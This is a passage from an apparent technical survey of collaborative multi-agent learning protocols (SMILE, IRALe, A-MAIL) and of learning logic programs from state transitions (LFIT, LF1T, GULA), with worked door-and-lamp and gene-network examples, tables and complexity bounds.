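Consulting critics one at a time is slow in a large group. The 2010 paper proposes a broadcast version where the learner sends its hypothesis to all the critics at once. Each critic either accepts the hypothesis or returns every counterexample it has, and the learner uses them all in its next revision.

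The paper also introduces *forgetting*. Normally the learner keeps the counterexamples that critics send, so copies build up across the group. With forgetting, the learner deletes these copies at the end of the revision. The theorem still holds because the agent that first received an example from the environment always keeps it, so K loses nothing.

The researchers tested the four combinations with groups of 10 to 200 agents. Sequential revision with forgetting was very accurate with 10 agents but became less accurate as the group grew. It also came to need too much communication to be practical, because critics had to keep resending forgotten examples. Broadcasting without forgetting did worse than the original protocol with 10 or 20 agents but was among the most accurate methods with many agents. Broadcasting with forgetting did well at every group size and needed the least computation.

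Bourgne and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A learner with few examples in memory can try quite different hypotheses, while one that receives many counterexamples at once makes fewer and more constrained revisions. Forgetting therefore increases the variation in the hypotheses tried, and broadcasting reduces it. A learner that varies its hypotheses too little misses good ones, but one that varies them too much loses what earlier revisions achieved.

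The 2012 paper limits each agent's memory to a fixed number of examples, which can keep a revision from ever ending. A learner may forget one counterexample while dealing with the next, propose a hypothesis that the forgotten one contradicts, and repeat this indefinitely. To prevent that, each critic counts how many times it has sent each example and, once the count reaches a limit, ignores that example for the rest of the revision. The protocol then guarantees only that the final hypothesis agrees with the examples still in the group's memory, apart from those the critics are ignoring. The hypothesis may contradict examples that every agent has forgotten.

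Despite this, a moderate limit sometimes improved accuracy. On the xor problem, ten agents with unlimited memory reached 80.5%. With room for 20 examples each, they reached 97.1% when they gave priority to counterexamples from their own experience and critics could send an example up to ten times. Together, the ten limited memories could hold all 100 examples twice, so the limit mainly reduced the number of copies. Accuracy fell sharply when the limit was tighter relative to the number of examples. On the multiplexer with 200 examples, ten agents scored 93.9% with unlimited memory but between 62.6% and 68.9% with room for 20 examples each, and the run timed out in one configuration.

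### Networks and separate hypotheses

The original protocol requires every agent to be able to reach every other. *Multiagent Incremental Learning in Networks* (Bourgne, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2008) restricted communication to a network, still with the aim of one hypothesis consistent with all the examples. The first mechanism lost accuracy on some network shapes. *Learning in a fixed or evolving network of agents* (Bourgne, El Fallah-Seghrouchni and Soldano, 2009) proposed several improvements and tested variants for networks whose links change.

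*Designing Protocols for Abductive Hypothesis Refinement in Dynamic Multiagent Environments* (2014) deals with agents that each see part of a changing situation and can talk only in pairs, when time and the network allow. It relies on a "compositional" consistency relation, a condition similar in kind to additivity.

*Collaborative Concept Learning* (Bourgne, Bouthinon and colleagues, 2009) introduced iSMILE, a variant in which agents still answer each other's proposals with counterexamples, but each keeps its own hypothesis and ignores the others'. This takes more time and loses part of the group's learning ability. In return, the agents can combine their different predictions when they classify a new example, which brings the usual benefits of ensemble methods (averaging or voting over several learners). The guarantee of consistency is also weaker. An agent's hypothesis agrees with all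 the group's examples when the agent finishes its own revision, but an example that another agent receives later may contradict it.

Later work restored a group-wide guarantee on networks. *Waves* (Veillon, Bourgne and Soldano, 2017) divides time into turns. The agents collect new observations at the start of each turn, then interact in parallel until every agent's hypothesis takes all the group's observations into account, which is another form of the slow learning assumption. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Better Collective Learning with Consistency Guarantees* (2018), addresses two weaknesses of the protocol: agents regenerate hypotheses that the group has already considered, and their hypotheses can become too similar. Too much similarity can remove the group's accuracy advantage over an isolated agent, which fits the 2010 explanation in terms of search.

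Some later research on how agents reconcile their beliefs does not involve learning from examples. AIhub's *How can we characterize consensus in a network of agents?* (2026) describes agents that each begin with beliefs about a shared situation and revise them as messages pass along directed links of influence. The aim is to determine which final beliefs the group can agree on. This kind of agreement differs from mas-consistency, which requires the agents' common hypothesis to fit what they have observed.

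### Communities that learn how actions work

The clearest demonstration of SMILE outside concept learning is in learning action models. The program IRALe learns STRIPS-like rules from an agent's own experience. Each observation consists of a state, an action and its effect. An observation is a counterexample if the current rules predict the wrong effect, and the agent stores only its counterexamples. Here, Cons(T, O) means that the rules T correctly predict the effect in every observation in O. This condition is additive because it can be checked one observation at a time.

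Rodrigues and colleagues tested communities of 1, 5 and 30 such agents in a world of coloured blocks. Moving block *a* onto block *b* works only if they have the same colour. Otherwise *a* stays where it is and takes the colour of *b*. With seven blocks and two colours, the world has nearly 5 million states, and seven rules describe the effects of the move. Each agent worked in its own copy of the world, pursued random goals that an external program gave it, and kept its own rules as in iSMILE. The table shows what each agent needed, on average, to reach an accuracy of about 97%.

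| Agents | Actions per agent | Counterexamples in memory | Of these, from own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 21.31 | 21.31 |
| 5 | 100 | 21.32 | 6.16 |
| 30 | 30 | 21.36 | 2.00 |

In every case an agent needed about 21 counterexamples, but in the largest community only two of them came from its own mistakes. Each agent took fewer actions than an agent learning alone, but the community took more in total. Thirty agents taking 30 actions each take 900, compared with 250 for the single agent.

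Communication between the agents stayed manageable. *Multi Agent Learning of Relational Action Models* (2014), a second paper by the same researchers, proves that a community of *n* agents that has received *m* examples makes fewer than *m* × *n* local revisions in total. In their experiment with 30 agents, each agent's rules reached 99% accuracy after 40 actions, by which point it had exchanged an average of 200 messages, compared with a worst-case bound of 40 × 31 × 29, or nearly 36,000.

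These agents received their goals from outside and did not try to infer each other's. However, an observer could use the rules they learned as background knowledge to infer goals.

### Induction by argument

Santiago Ontañón and Enric Plaza's *Coordinated inductive learning using argumentation-based communication* (2014) describes A-MAIL, another way for agents to learn from examples scattered among them, in which they argue about rules. Each agent first learns a set of rules from its own examples and sends them to the others. An agent attacks any rule that conflicts with its own data, using a counterexample or a rule of its own. The agent that proposed the rule can defend it, but must revise its hypothesis if the rule is defeated. The agents may finish with different hypotheses, as long as each hypothesis fits all the agents' data. Because much of what they exchange is rules, they reveal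 fewer examples.

A-MAIL does not require rules to be perfect. An agent's confidence in a rule is

(*p* + 1) / (*p* + *q* + 2),

where *p* is the number of the agent's examples that the rule covers correctly and *q* the number it covers wrongly. The agent finds a rule acceptable if its confidence reaches a chosen threshold. Take the rule that the agent has succeeded whenever the door is closed. For observer B, who has the second trace, the rule covers one positive example and no negative one, so its confidence is 2/3. For observer A it covers one of each, which gives 2/4. With a threshold of 0.6, B would accept the rule and A would not. In SMILE, A's single counterexample would settle the matter. A confidence threshold is more forgiving of mislabelled examples, but it no longer guarantees that the result fits every one.

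Ontañón, Dellunde and colleagues (2012), in *A Defeasible Reasoning Model of Inductive Concept Learning from Examples and Communication*, earlier studied the strict case, in which an acceptable rule covers at least one positive example and no negative one. They showed that agents who combine induction with argument arrive at the same theories as a single agent with all the data. Part of the reason is that a rule acceptable for the pooled examples covers a positive example that some agent holds, and no negative example that any agent holds. That agent could therefore have found the rule alone, so the others only need to eliminate bad rules. Ontañón and Plaza note that the result applies only to Boolean concepts and comes without an algorithm or protocol.

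In the original door-and-lamp world, observer A can find four acceptable terms: "on", "closed, on", "on, in" and "closed, on, in". Observer B can also find four: "closed", "closed, on", "closed, out" and "closed, on, out". B's example s5 eliminates "on", and A's example s2 eliminates "closed". Five different terms remain, the same five that a single agent would find from all six states.

This equivalence does not hold for SMILE. Given the same data, the two observers of the four episodes reached a different formula from the lone observer. They differed because SMILE keeps one hypothesis, which depends on the order of events, while the 2012 result covers every hypothesis the examples permit. To settle on one formula, the agents still need a preference such as simplicity, just as a single learner does.

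## Learning the rules of change from state transitions: LFIT, 2013

The agents in the coloured-blocks experiments learned what their own actions do. Many systems, such as genes that switch one another on and off, also change when nobody acts on them. In *Learning from interpretation transition*, Inoue, Ribeiro and Sakama (2013) set out to learn the rules of any such system from pairs of states, one recorded before a step and one after it. They called the framework LFIT and its basic algorithm LF1T, for learning from one-step transitions. They prove that LF1T's rules reproduce every transition it was given. An agent's behaviour is also a series of transitions, so an observer can apply the method to it, but the resulting rules do not include the agent's goals.

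### A logic program as a transition system

Here every variable is either true or false, and we can write a state as the set of variables that are true in it. With three variables *p*, *q* and *r*, {p, r} is the state in which *p* and *r* are true and *q* is false, and {} is the state in which all three are false. Logicians call such a set an *interpretation*, which is where the framework gets its name.

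A *normal logic program* is a set of rules whose conditions, together called the *body*, may require an atom to be true or to be false. Inoue and colleagues use this example:

- p ← q
- q ← p ∧ r
- r ← ¬p

As a rule of change, the first line means that *p* will be true at the next step if *q* is true now. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The *immediate consequence operator* T_P applies all the rules of a program P to a state I at once and collects the heads of the rules whose conditions hold:

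T_P(I) = { h(R) : R ∈ P, b⁺(R) ⊆ I and b⁻(R) ∩ I = ∅ }.

Here h(R) is the head of rule R, b⁺(R) is the set of atoms it requires to be true, and b⁻(R) is the set it requires to be false. In the state {p, q, r}, the first rule gives *p* and the second gives *q*. The third does not apply, because *p* is true. The next state is therefore {p, q}.

Applying T_P repeatedly to the eight possible states produces two chains:

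- {p, q, r} → {p, q} → {p} → {} → {r} → {r} → …
- {q, r} → {p, r} → {q} → {p, r} → …

The first chain settles into one state and the second into a cycle of two. That final state or cycle is called an *attractor*, and the states that lead to it form its *basin of attraction*. Every chain ends in an attractor because a system with finitely many states and fixed rules must eventually repeat a state. Biologists use the same structure, which they call a Boolean network, to model gene regulation.

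Learning works in the opposite direction, from a set E of observed pairs (I, J) to a program P such that J = T_P(I) for every pair. *Set-like operations on propositional logic programs* (2026) still defines the task this way. Since T_P gives exactly one next state for each state, no program can fit data in which the same state has two different successors.

This amounts to one concept-learning problem for each variable. For *r*, the positive examples are the observed states for which *r* is true in the next state, and the other observed states are negative examples. The bodies of the rules for *r*, joined by "or", form a DNF that must be consistent with these examples.

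### The LF1T algorithm

LF1T starts with an empty program, or with one that the user already has, and processes the transitions one at a time.

1. Take a transition (I, J) from E.
2. For each atom A in J, build the most specific rule with A as its head. Its body is a complete description of I, with every atom outside I negated.
3. If a rule already in the program subsumes the new one, discard the new one.
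4. Otherwise add it, generalise rules where possible, and remove every rule that another subsumes.
5. Stop when no transitions remain.

The generalisation in step 4 uses *resolution*. Suppose two rules have the same head and the same conditions, except that one requires an atom to be true and the other requires it to be false. That atom makes no difference, so the learner can drop it and merge the rules. For example, "p ← ¬p ∧ q ∧ r" and "p ← ¬p ∧ q ∧ ¬r" become "p ← ¬p ∧ q". Inoue and colleagues call this *naive resolution*.

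*Ground resolution* allows a looser match. Suppose rules R₁ and R₂ have the same head, and R₁ contains a condition p while R₂ contains its opposite, not p. If all of R₂'s other conditions also appear in R₁, the learner can drop p from R₁.

The table follows the ground version through the eight transitions of the example.

| Step | Transition | New rules after generalisation | Program afterwards |
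|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {q, r} → {p, r} | p ← ¬p ∧ q ∧ r; r ← ¬p ∧ q ∧ r | these two rules |
| 2 | {p, r} → {q} | q ← p ∧ ¬q ∧ r | all three rules |
| 3 | {q} → {p, r} | p ← ¬p ∧ q; r ← ¬p ∧ q | p ← ¬p ∧ q; q ← p ∧ ¬q ∧ r; r ← ¬p ∧ q |
| 4 | {p, q, r} → {p, q} | p ← q ∧ r; q ← p ∧ r | p ← ¬p ∧ q; p ← q ∧ r; q ← p ∧ r; r ← ¬p ∧ q |
| 5 | {p, q} → {p} | p ← q | p ← q; q ← p ∧ r; r ← ¬p ∧ q |
| 6 | {p} → {} | none | unchanged |
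| 7 | {} → {r} | r ← ¬p ∧ ¬r | p ← q; q ← p ∧ r; r ← ¬p ∧ q; r ← ¬p ∧ ¬r |
| 8 | {r} → {r} | r ← ¬p | p ← q; q ← p ∧ r; r ← ¬p |

Step 4 shows why ground resolution is safe. The most specific new rule for *p* is "p ← p ∧ q ∧ r", and the program already contains "p ← ¬p ∧ q". The new rule requires *p* to be true, while the older one requires it to be false, and the older rule's other condition, *q*, also appears in the new rule. LF1T therefore shortens the new rule to "p ← q ∧ r". When *q* and *r* are both true, the new transition supports the conclusion if *p* is true, and the older rule already gives it if *p* is false.

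The last program is the original one. The naive version also finds this program, but it has to store every rule it discards, because a later rule may need one of them as its exact partner. At step 4, for example, it shortens the new rule for *p* by pairing it with "p ← ¬p ∧ q ∧ r", which it discarded at step 3.

### What the guarantee covers

Inoue and colleagues call a program *complete* for E if T_P(I) = J for every pair (I, J) in E, and *sound* for E if T_P(I) never equals a state other than J for any such pair. They prove that LF1T's output is both, with either kind of resolution. The two properties are equivalent because T_P gives a single next state, and the paper presents soundness as a corollary of completeness.

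The proof begins with the program P\* that contains every most specific rule and no generalisations. Each of these rules applies only in the state it describes, so in an observed state I, the rules of P\* produce exactly the atoms of J.

It remains to show that generalising does not change T_P. A rule obtained by naive resolution applies in exactly the states where one of its two parents did. Ground resolution makes R₁ apply in additional states, but R₂ already applied in all of them and has the same head. Removing a subsumed rule also has no effect, since the rule that subsumes it applies wherever it did.

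The published completeness proof relies partly on the observation that every rule in P\* has a more general counterpart in the final program. This is not enough by itself, because a rule that made *p* true in every state would be more general than any other rule for *p* but would wrongly predict *p* after the state {p}, whose successor is {}. The proof also needs the fact that resolution never extends a conclusion to a state where no earlier rule gave it.

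No rule in P\* applies in a state that LF1T has not seen, and resolution never changes this. If LF1T starts from an empty program and has no further assumptions, it therefore predicts {} as the successor of every unseen state.

For example, the program after step 3 reproduces all three transitions seen so far, so it is complete and sound for them. But none of its rules applies in the unseen state {p, q, r}, because one requires *q* to be false and the other two require *p* to be false. The program therefore gives {} as the next state, when the true successor is {p, q}. Of the five states still unseen, the program is right about only {p}, whose successor is {}.

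LF1T only builds rules for atoms that become true, so an atom is false in the next state unless T_P collects it as the head of a rule that applies. The learner therefore needs no new rule at step 6, where every atom becomes false. But when no rule for *p* applies, the program can't distinguish a state observed to make *p* false from one that was never observed. The decision rules for the door-and-lamp world gave no prediction for unseen states, whereas LF1T's program gives one that may be wrong.

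The convention also differs from the one in STRIPS, where a fact stays true until an action deletes it. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), which compares LFIT with its own learning system, the Apperception Engine, notes that LFIT does not assume this. An LFIT program needs a rule such as "closed ← closed" to keep a door closed when nobody touches it.

The same paper describes LF1T's generalisations as conservative, and an experiment in Ribeiro's *Studies on Learning Dynamics of Systems from State Transitions* (2015) supports this. Ribeiro gave LF1T increasing shares of the transitions from a 23-variable network model of how T-helper cells, a type of immune cell, develop.

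| Share of transitions seen | Rules | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 133 | 7.99 |
| 25% | 17 | 3.11 |
| 30% | 120 | 7.58 |

At 25% the program suddenly becomes small and general, which Ribeiro attributes to a cascade of generalisations. But all 17 rules include the conditions *x12* and *x20*. One of them, "x8 ← x12 ∧ x20", applies in 2²¹ = 2,097,152 states, and the sample contained 2,097,153 transitions. Since LF1T's rules apply only in states it has seen, the sample must have consisted almost entirely of the states where *x12* and *x20* are both true. The two conditions therefore reflect which states were sampled, and *x12* and *x20* need not be genes that influence all the others.

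### Cost, prior programs and trajectories

For *n* variables there are *n* possible heads and 3ⁿ possible bodies, because a body can require an atom, negate it or leave it out. The naive version may have to store a large part of this space. With all 2ⁿ transitions as input, and counting each comparison of two rules as one operation, Inoue and colleagues give these bounds:

| Version | Memory | Time |
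|---|---|---|
| Naive resolution | O(n · 3ⁿ) | O(n² · 9ⁿ) |
| Ground resolution | O(2ⁿ) | O(4ⁿ) |

With ground resolution, each additional variable roughly doubles the memory bound and quadruples the time bound. The amount of data needed is a more serious limit, since identifying the exact program may take all 2ⁿ transitions. A rule with *m* conditions applies in 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ states, and LF1T learns it only after processing the transitions from all of them. In the example, LF1T learned "r ← ¬p", which applies in four states, at step 8, after the last of the four. The shortest rules would be the most useful for prediction, but LF1T learns them too late to apply them to any unseen state.

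LF1T can stop after any transition with a program that fits every transition so far, and it can resume later from that program. Inoue and colleagues prove that adding transitions this way never makes the program less general. For every old rule, the new program contains either the same rule or one that subsumes it. The order of the observed transitions does not affect which of them the program reproduces, but Ribeiro notes that it can affect which rules the program contains. A later version of the algorithm removes this dependence by starting from the most general rules and specialising them.

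The starting program can also hold background knowledge from a person, but then the guarantee requires that knowledge to be correct. LF1T adds and generalises rules but never restricts one, so if a user supplies "r ← p" by mistake, no later transition will remove it. Inoue and colleagues claim completeness with or without a prior program, but with one, the claim holds only if the program does not contradict the new transitions.

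An observer usually records runs rather than isolated transitions, so Inoue and colleagues add a second procedure, LFBA (learning from basins of attraction), which takes whole trajectories. The observer follows the system from an initial state until a state recurs, and LFBA passes the transitions of each trajectory to LF1T in turn. In the three-variable example, the trajectory from {q, r} gives the same program as the first three steps above, and the one from {p, q, r} completes it, so two recordings replace eight separate experiments.

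One recording per attractor is not always enough to find the whole program. If the second recording started at {p}, it would still end in the attractor {r}, but it would miss {p, q} and {p, q, r}, and the learned program would be wrong about both. LFBA guarantees only that the program reproduces the observed trajectories. There can also be as many attractors as states. In a system where every variable keeps its value, each of the 2ⁿ states is its own attractor.

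### Gene networks and cellular automata

Inoue and colleagues tested LF1T on four published models of gene regulation. For each model, they generated all possible transitions, gave them to LF1T and compared the rules it learned with the original ones.

| Network | Variables | Original rules | Learned rules | Naive | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower development in thale cress | 15 | 28 | 241 | over 1 hour | 13.8 s |
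| Cell cycle of budding yeast | 12 | 54 | 54 | 6 min 1 s | 0.82 s |
| Cell cycle of fission yeast | 10 | 23 | 24 | 5.2 s | 0.07 s |
| Mammalian cell cycle | 10 | 22 | 22 | 5.8 s | 0.08 s |

The learner recovered the original rules for the two yeasts and the mammalian cell, plus one superfluous rule for fission yeast. For thale cress, it found only 12 of the 28 original rules and replaced the others with 229 longer ones. This happened because LF1T resolves two rules only when the result is more general than one of them. For example, it cannot derive "p ← p ∧ r" from "p ← p ∧ q" and "p ← ¬q ∧ r", although it follows from them. When the researchers fed the learned rules back in as input, the number of rules fell from 241 to 76, and a second pass gave the original 28.

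These tests show that LF1T can compress a complete table of transitions into readable rules, and that ground resolution makes this much faster. The tests did not measure prediction, because the learner had already seen every state. The researchers could not run networks with more than 20 variables because even generating the transitions took too long. They acknowledge that a biologist would never observe all the transitions of a real cell.

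Their experiment with cellular automata did produce rules that hold for unseen states. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once. In the automaton known as Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
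| Next value of centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner watched a ring of four cells pass through 0010, 0110, 1110 and 1011 and return to 1110. It also received two assumptions, that only a cell and its neighbours matter, and that the same rule holds at every position and time. It learned four rules, by which a cell will be 1 at the next step if any of these conditions holds:

- the cell is 1 and its right neighbour is 0;
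- the cell is 1 and its left neighbour is 0;
- its left neighbour is 0 and its right neighbour is 1;
- the cell is 0 and its right neighbour is 1.

One of the middle two rules is redundant, but together the rules are equivalent to the table and hold for a row of any length. The learner received transitions from only four of the ring's 16 states. It could generalise because the assumptions that position is irrelevant and that only three cells matter leave just eight situations to learn, all of which appear in the first three states. Without the second assumption, the learner produced rules for particular cells, such as "cell 3 becomes 1 if cell 4 is 1", which are not part of Rule 110.

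*Making sense of sensory input* points out that LFIT received the spatial arrangement of the cells as background knowledge, whereas the Apperception Engine had to work it out. Someone observing an agent rarely has such strong background knowledge. A person's habits may differ between rooms and times of day, and usually nobody can list in advance the few variables that affect each choice.

### From rules of change to an agent

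Suppose an observer gives LF1T the two door-and-lamp episodes without the actions. With the atoms "closed", "on" and "inside", the first episode is {inside} → {closed, inside} → {closed, on, inside}, and the second is {} → {on} → {closed, on}. LF1T finds a program that reproduces all four transitions. For the unseen state {on, inside}, the program predicts {}, so the lamp goes off and the agent is outside. The door closes partly because of how doors work and partly because the agent chose to close it, and the program mixes these two causes.

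To handle outside interference with a system, Inoue and colleagues suggest cutting the recording at each external event and learning only from the transitions before and after it. An observer who treated the agent's actions as external events would discard the transitions of interest, so the actions must be included in the data.

If the "before" half of each pair includes the action, LFIT learns an action model. Inoue (2016), in *LFIT*, describes this use for robots that learn from triplets of a state, an action and the next state. In one example, a robot that executes "move north" reaches the next square with probability 0.3 if there is no obstacle. Martínez, Ribeiro and colleagues (2015) added probabilities in a later extension of LFIT, described in *Learning Probabilistic Action Models from Interpretation Transitions*. Planning researchers also have learners designed for STRIPS. One is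 SIFT, which learns from traces of actions and, according to *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026), is sound, complete and able to handle large problems. As with any action model, the rules don't depend on the robot's goals.

If the "before" half is the state and the "after" half is the action, the result is a decision model. From the two door-and-lamp episodes, with the bodies limited to the three state variables, LF1T returns the four decision rules given earlier. The final "stop" in each trace adds something new. LF1T first builds "stop ← closed ∧ on ∧ inside" and "stop ← closed ∧ on ∧ ¬inside", and then merges them into

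stop ← closed ∧ on.

The body of this rule is the agent's goal, but LFIT learns it only as a condition under which the agent stops. LF1T would learn a rule in the same way for an agent that always stopped because its battery ran out or its shift ended. The observer can read the body as a goal only by assuming that the agent stops when, and because, it has what it wants.

Researchers have used LFIT to describe decisions without attributing goals. *Symbolic AI for XAI* (2020) applies it to a neural network that evaluates job candidates, producing a readable set of rules that match the network's outputs. In *Learning Inference by Induction*, Sakama, Ribeiro and Inoue (2015) treat a reasoner as a system that turns one set of accepted statements into another, and use LF1T to recover the rules of inference. If the reasoner accepts "p" and "if p then r" and concludes "r", LF1T learns that step as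 a general rule. Inoue reports that LF1T learns a fallacy just as readily if the reasoner commits it, such as concluding "p" from "q" and "if p then q". The learned rules don't show whether behaviour was intended or a mistake, as with the football players who went home at the wrong moment.

Ribeiro's thesis opens with an example that is closer to inferring what people want. Pink invites Blue, Brown and Yellow to a party, and at first all three are coming. Then Yellow drops out, followed by Brown and then Blue, and finally Yellow decides to come after all. Ribeiro suggests that Pink could use LFIT to find out who likes or dislikes whom. If *p*, *q* and *r* stand for Blue, Brown and Yellow coming, these changes match the first of the two chains above, so the three-variable program fits them. Blue comes if Brown does, Brown comes if Blue and Yellow both do, and Yellow comes if Blue does not.

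But LF1T would not find that program from this evening alone. If the recording includes Yellow sticking to her final decision, LF1T learns that she comes if neither Blue nor Brown does. This rule is consistent with Yellow disliking Blue, Brown or both. It is also consistent with her not wanting Pink to be alone, which is the reason Ribeiro's own story gives. More evenings could show whether Brown's presence matters, but they would only improve the rules about when Yellow comes.

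A system can settle into an attractor without having it as a goal. In Inoue's account of the budding yeast network, most of the 4,096 possible states lead to the same attractor, much as an agent might reach its goal from many starting points, but the 54 rules describe only how genes affect one another.

LFIT also works only with the variables in the recording, and an agent's goal is usually hidden. *Making sense of sensory input* illustrates the problem with an object that has property *p* at the first two moments and property *q* at all later ones. The state *p* is followed first by *p* and then by *q*, so no program that uses only these two properties can fit the sequence. The Apperception Engine solves the problem by introducing unobserved properties that work as a counter, but LFIT does not introduce such properties. An agent that wants the lamp on one evening and off the next can produce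 the same kind of conflict, because it acts differently in what looks like the same state. An observer could resolve the conflict by adding a variable for the current goal, but would then have to supply its values, as Könik and Laird's expert did with annotations.

An action model can still help an observer infer a goal, because it shows which states the agent could have reached but did not. In the first door-and-lamp episode, the agent could have walked outside before it stopped, but it stayed inside. This suggests that being outside was not part of its goal, if it was free to leave and knew it could. Researchers have since proposed passing LFIT's results to a goal learner.

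## LFIT with chance, delay and missing data, 2014 to 2026

LF1T's guarantee applies to systems where each state always has the same successor, and the rules it learns apply only in observed states. Recordings of an agent rarely suit this method. An agent with a goal tends to follow a few routes, so most states are never recorded, and it may act differently in what looks like the same state.

Suppose an observer of the door-and-lamp world records only the door and the lamp. The agent wants the door closed and the lamp on, and changes one thing at a time. When it has both to do, it sometimes starts with the door and sometimes with the lamp. These are all the transitions:

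- (open, off) → (closed, off) or (open, on)
- (closed, off) → (closed, on)
- (open, on) → (closed, on)
- (closed, on) → (closed, on)

From these, LF1T learns two rules without conditions: the door will be closed at the next step, and the lamp will be on. From (open, off), these rules combine the results of two different choices into one successor, although the agent never makes both changes at once.

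Research on the deterministic task continues. *Set-like operations on propositional logic programs* shows how to combine two programs into one whose next state contains only the atoms that both predict. This doesn't help here because if one program predicts only "closed" and the other only "on", the combination predicts neither, so the agent would do nothing.

### Memory, hidden causes and chance

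Sometimes a state has two different successors because the next state also depends on earlier states. Inoue (2016) lists an extension called LFkT for Markov(k) systems, in which the next state depends on the last *k* states. For example, in the sequence p, p, q, q, …, *p* leads to both *p* and *q*, but the last two states determine the next one, since *q* follows (p, p), (p, q) and (q, q).

Treating the last *k* states as one long state makes such a system memoryless. LF1T's guarantee then applies, provided that the same history always has the same successor. The observer has to choose *k*, and two steps would not be enough if the sequence began with *p* three times. Longer histories also need more data. Three true-or-false variables have 8 states but 512 histories of length three, and a purposeful agent will produce very few of them.

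If nothing in the recording explains the difference, the cause may be hidden. The Apperception Engine, by Evans and his co-authors, can then introduce an unobserved property. *Making sense of sensory input* reports that many of the engine's tasks have no solution without one. The engine can also work out earlier and missing values, whereas LFIT only predicts later ones. But unlike the engine's rules, LFIT's rules can require an atom to be false.

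A hidden property could represent an agent's current goal. But the engine would introduce it only because it makes the sequence fit, so the observer would still have to argue that it stands for something the agent wants.

An observer can also treat the choice as random, as the probabilistic extension by Martínez and colleagues does. This keeps information about how often an agent prefers one route. However, a finite recording provides only an estimate of each probability, so the result no longer has LF1T's exact guarantee.

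### GULA: rules for what may happen next

Ribeiro, Folschette and colleagues (2021), in *Learning any memory-less discrete semantics for dynamical systems represented by logic programs*, describe GULA, the General Usage LFIT Algorithm, which they first published in 2018. GULA needs neither probabilities nor hidden causes, because its rules state what can happen rather than what will. A rule has the form

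v₀ = x₀ ← v₁ = x₁ ∧ … ∧ vₘ = xₘ

and means that v₀ *can* have the value x₀ at the next step if all the conditions hold now. Variables may have more than two values, and each value has its own rules.

GULA keeps the variables before a step separate from those after it, and the two sets need not match. It can therefore learn either an action model or a decision model, depending on which set includes the agent's action.

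Where LF1T generalises its rules, GULA specialises them, as did an earlier algorithm described in *Learning Prime Implicant Conditions From Interpretation Transition*. For each value of each variable, it does the following:

1. Collect the negative examples, which are the observed states after which the variable never had that value.
2. Start with one rule for the value, without conditions.
3. For each negative example *s*, remove every rule R that matches it and add R's *least specialisations*.
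4. Discard any rule that another rule subsumes.

Each least specialisation adds one condition to R, on a variable that R does not yet mention and with a value that differs from the one in *s*:

L(R, s) = { head(R) ← body(R) ∪ {v = x} : v is not in body(R), and v ≠ x in s }.

Together, the new rules match every state that R matched except *s*. If R already has a condition on every variable, no condition can be added, so R is removed without a replacement.

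For "the door can be open at the next step", the negative examples are (closed, off), (open, on) and (closed, on). The table shows the conditions of the rules at each stage.

| Negative example | Rules that match it | Their specialisations | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed, off | no conditions | open; on | open; on |
| open, on | open; on | open, off; closed, on | open, off; closed, on |
| closed, on | closed, on | none | open, off |

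The rule for the lamp being off is the same by symmetry. "The door can be closed" and "the lamp can be on" have no negative examples, so they keep their rules without conditions. The complete program is:

- door = closed ← (no conditions)
- door = open ← door = open ∧ lamp = off
- lamp = on ← (no conditions)
- lamp = off ← door = open ∧ lamp = off

In (open, off), all four rules apply, so the door can next be open or closed and the lamp can be on or off. In the other three states, the only possible next values are "closed" and "on".

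### From possible values to possible states

These rules give possible values for each variable separately. To combine them into whole states, the observer also needs a *semantics*, a policy for which variables may change together. Ribeiro and colleagues study three. In the *synchronous* semantics, all variables update at once. In the *asynchronous* one, exactly one variable changes at each step, unless none can. In the *general* one, any subset may change.

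Under the synchronous semantics, the program above allows four successors of (open, off). Two of these, the state where neither value changes and the state where both change, never occur. Under the asynchronous semantics, the program allows exactly the observed transitions.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if GULA learns from all the transitions a program produces under any one of the three semantics, the learned program produces the same transitions under that semantics. However, the rules alone may not show which semantics to use. In one example, two variables inhibit each other, and GULA learns the same eight rules from the asynchronous transitions as from the general ones, although the two sets of transitions differ.

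A second algorithm, the Synchronizer, removes the need to know the semantics. It runs GULA once to learn the possible values, then again to learn *constraints*, which are combinations of values before and after a step that never occur. For the door and lamp, two constraints are enough:

- The next state is never (open, off).
- (closed, on) never directly follows (open, off).

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, with these constraints, the Synchronizer can reproduce any given set of transitions exactly under the synchronous semantics. The constraints make the search larger, because each can mention variables from both before and after the step. The algorithm reached its 1,000-second limit on networks with seven variables.

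### What GULA guarantees, and where data are missing

GULA always terminates and returns what Ribeiro and colleagues call the *optimal program* for the observed transitions. This program has the following properties:

- Whenever a rule matches an observed state, the value in its head occurred at least once after that state.
- For every observed transition, the rules allow the observed next value of each variable.
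- In every possible state, the rules allow at least one next value for each variable.
- Any other rule that agrees with the observations is subsumed by a rule in the program, and no rule in the program subsumes another.

Only one program has all these properties, so the order of the recordings does not affect the result. The last property is the most useful for goal inference because it means GULA returns every minimal explanation.

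Suppose the observer goes back to the six states of the two original episodes, this time including the agent's location, and asks GULA when the agent can stop. It returns three rules:

- stop ← closed ∧ on
- stop ← on ∧ inside
- stop ← closed ∧ outside

LF1T returned only the first. The other two apply partly to states the agent was never in, (open, on, in) and (closed, off, out), and the recordings do not show whether it would stop there. GULA's output therefore shows the observer that "closed and on" is not the only possible reading.

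In an unseen state, GULA's program allows every value of every variable, so the observer learns nothing about what would happen. This is safer than LF1T's default, which makes everything false. GULA is less cautious about observed states, where it treats the recorded successors as the only possible ones. If the agent started with the door in every recording, GULA would learn that the lamp can come on only if it is already on or the door is already closed. The rule makes this order a requirement, though it may be only a habit or a coincidence.

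GULA also ignores how often each transition occurs, so it learns the same program from an agent that starts with the door nine times out of ten as from one that does so half the time.

### Cost, and the faster PRIDE

Let *n* be the larger of the numbers of "before" and "after" variables, *d* the largest number of values a variable can have, and |T| the number of transitions. In the worst case, GULA's running time is

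O(|T|² + |T| · (2n⁴d²ⁿ⁺² + 2n³dⁿ⁺¹)),

and its memory use is O(d²ⁿ + 2ndⁿ⁺¹ + ndⁿ⁺²). Both grow exponentially with the number of variables.

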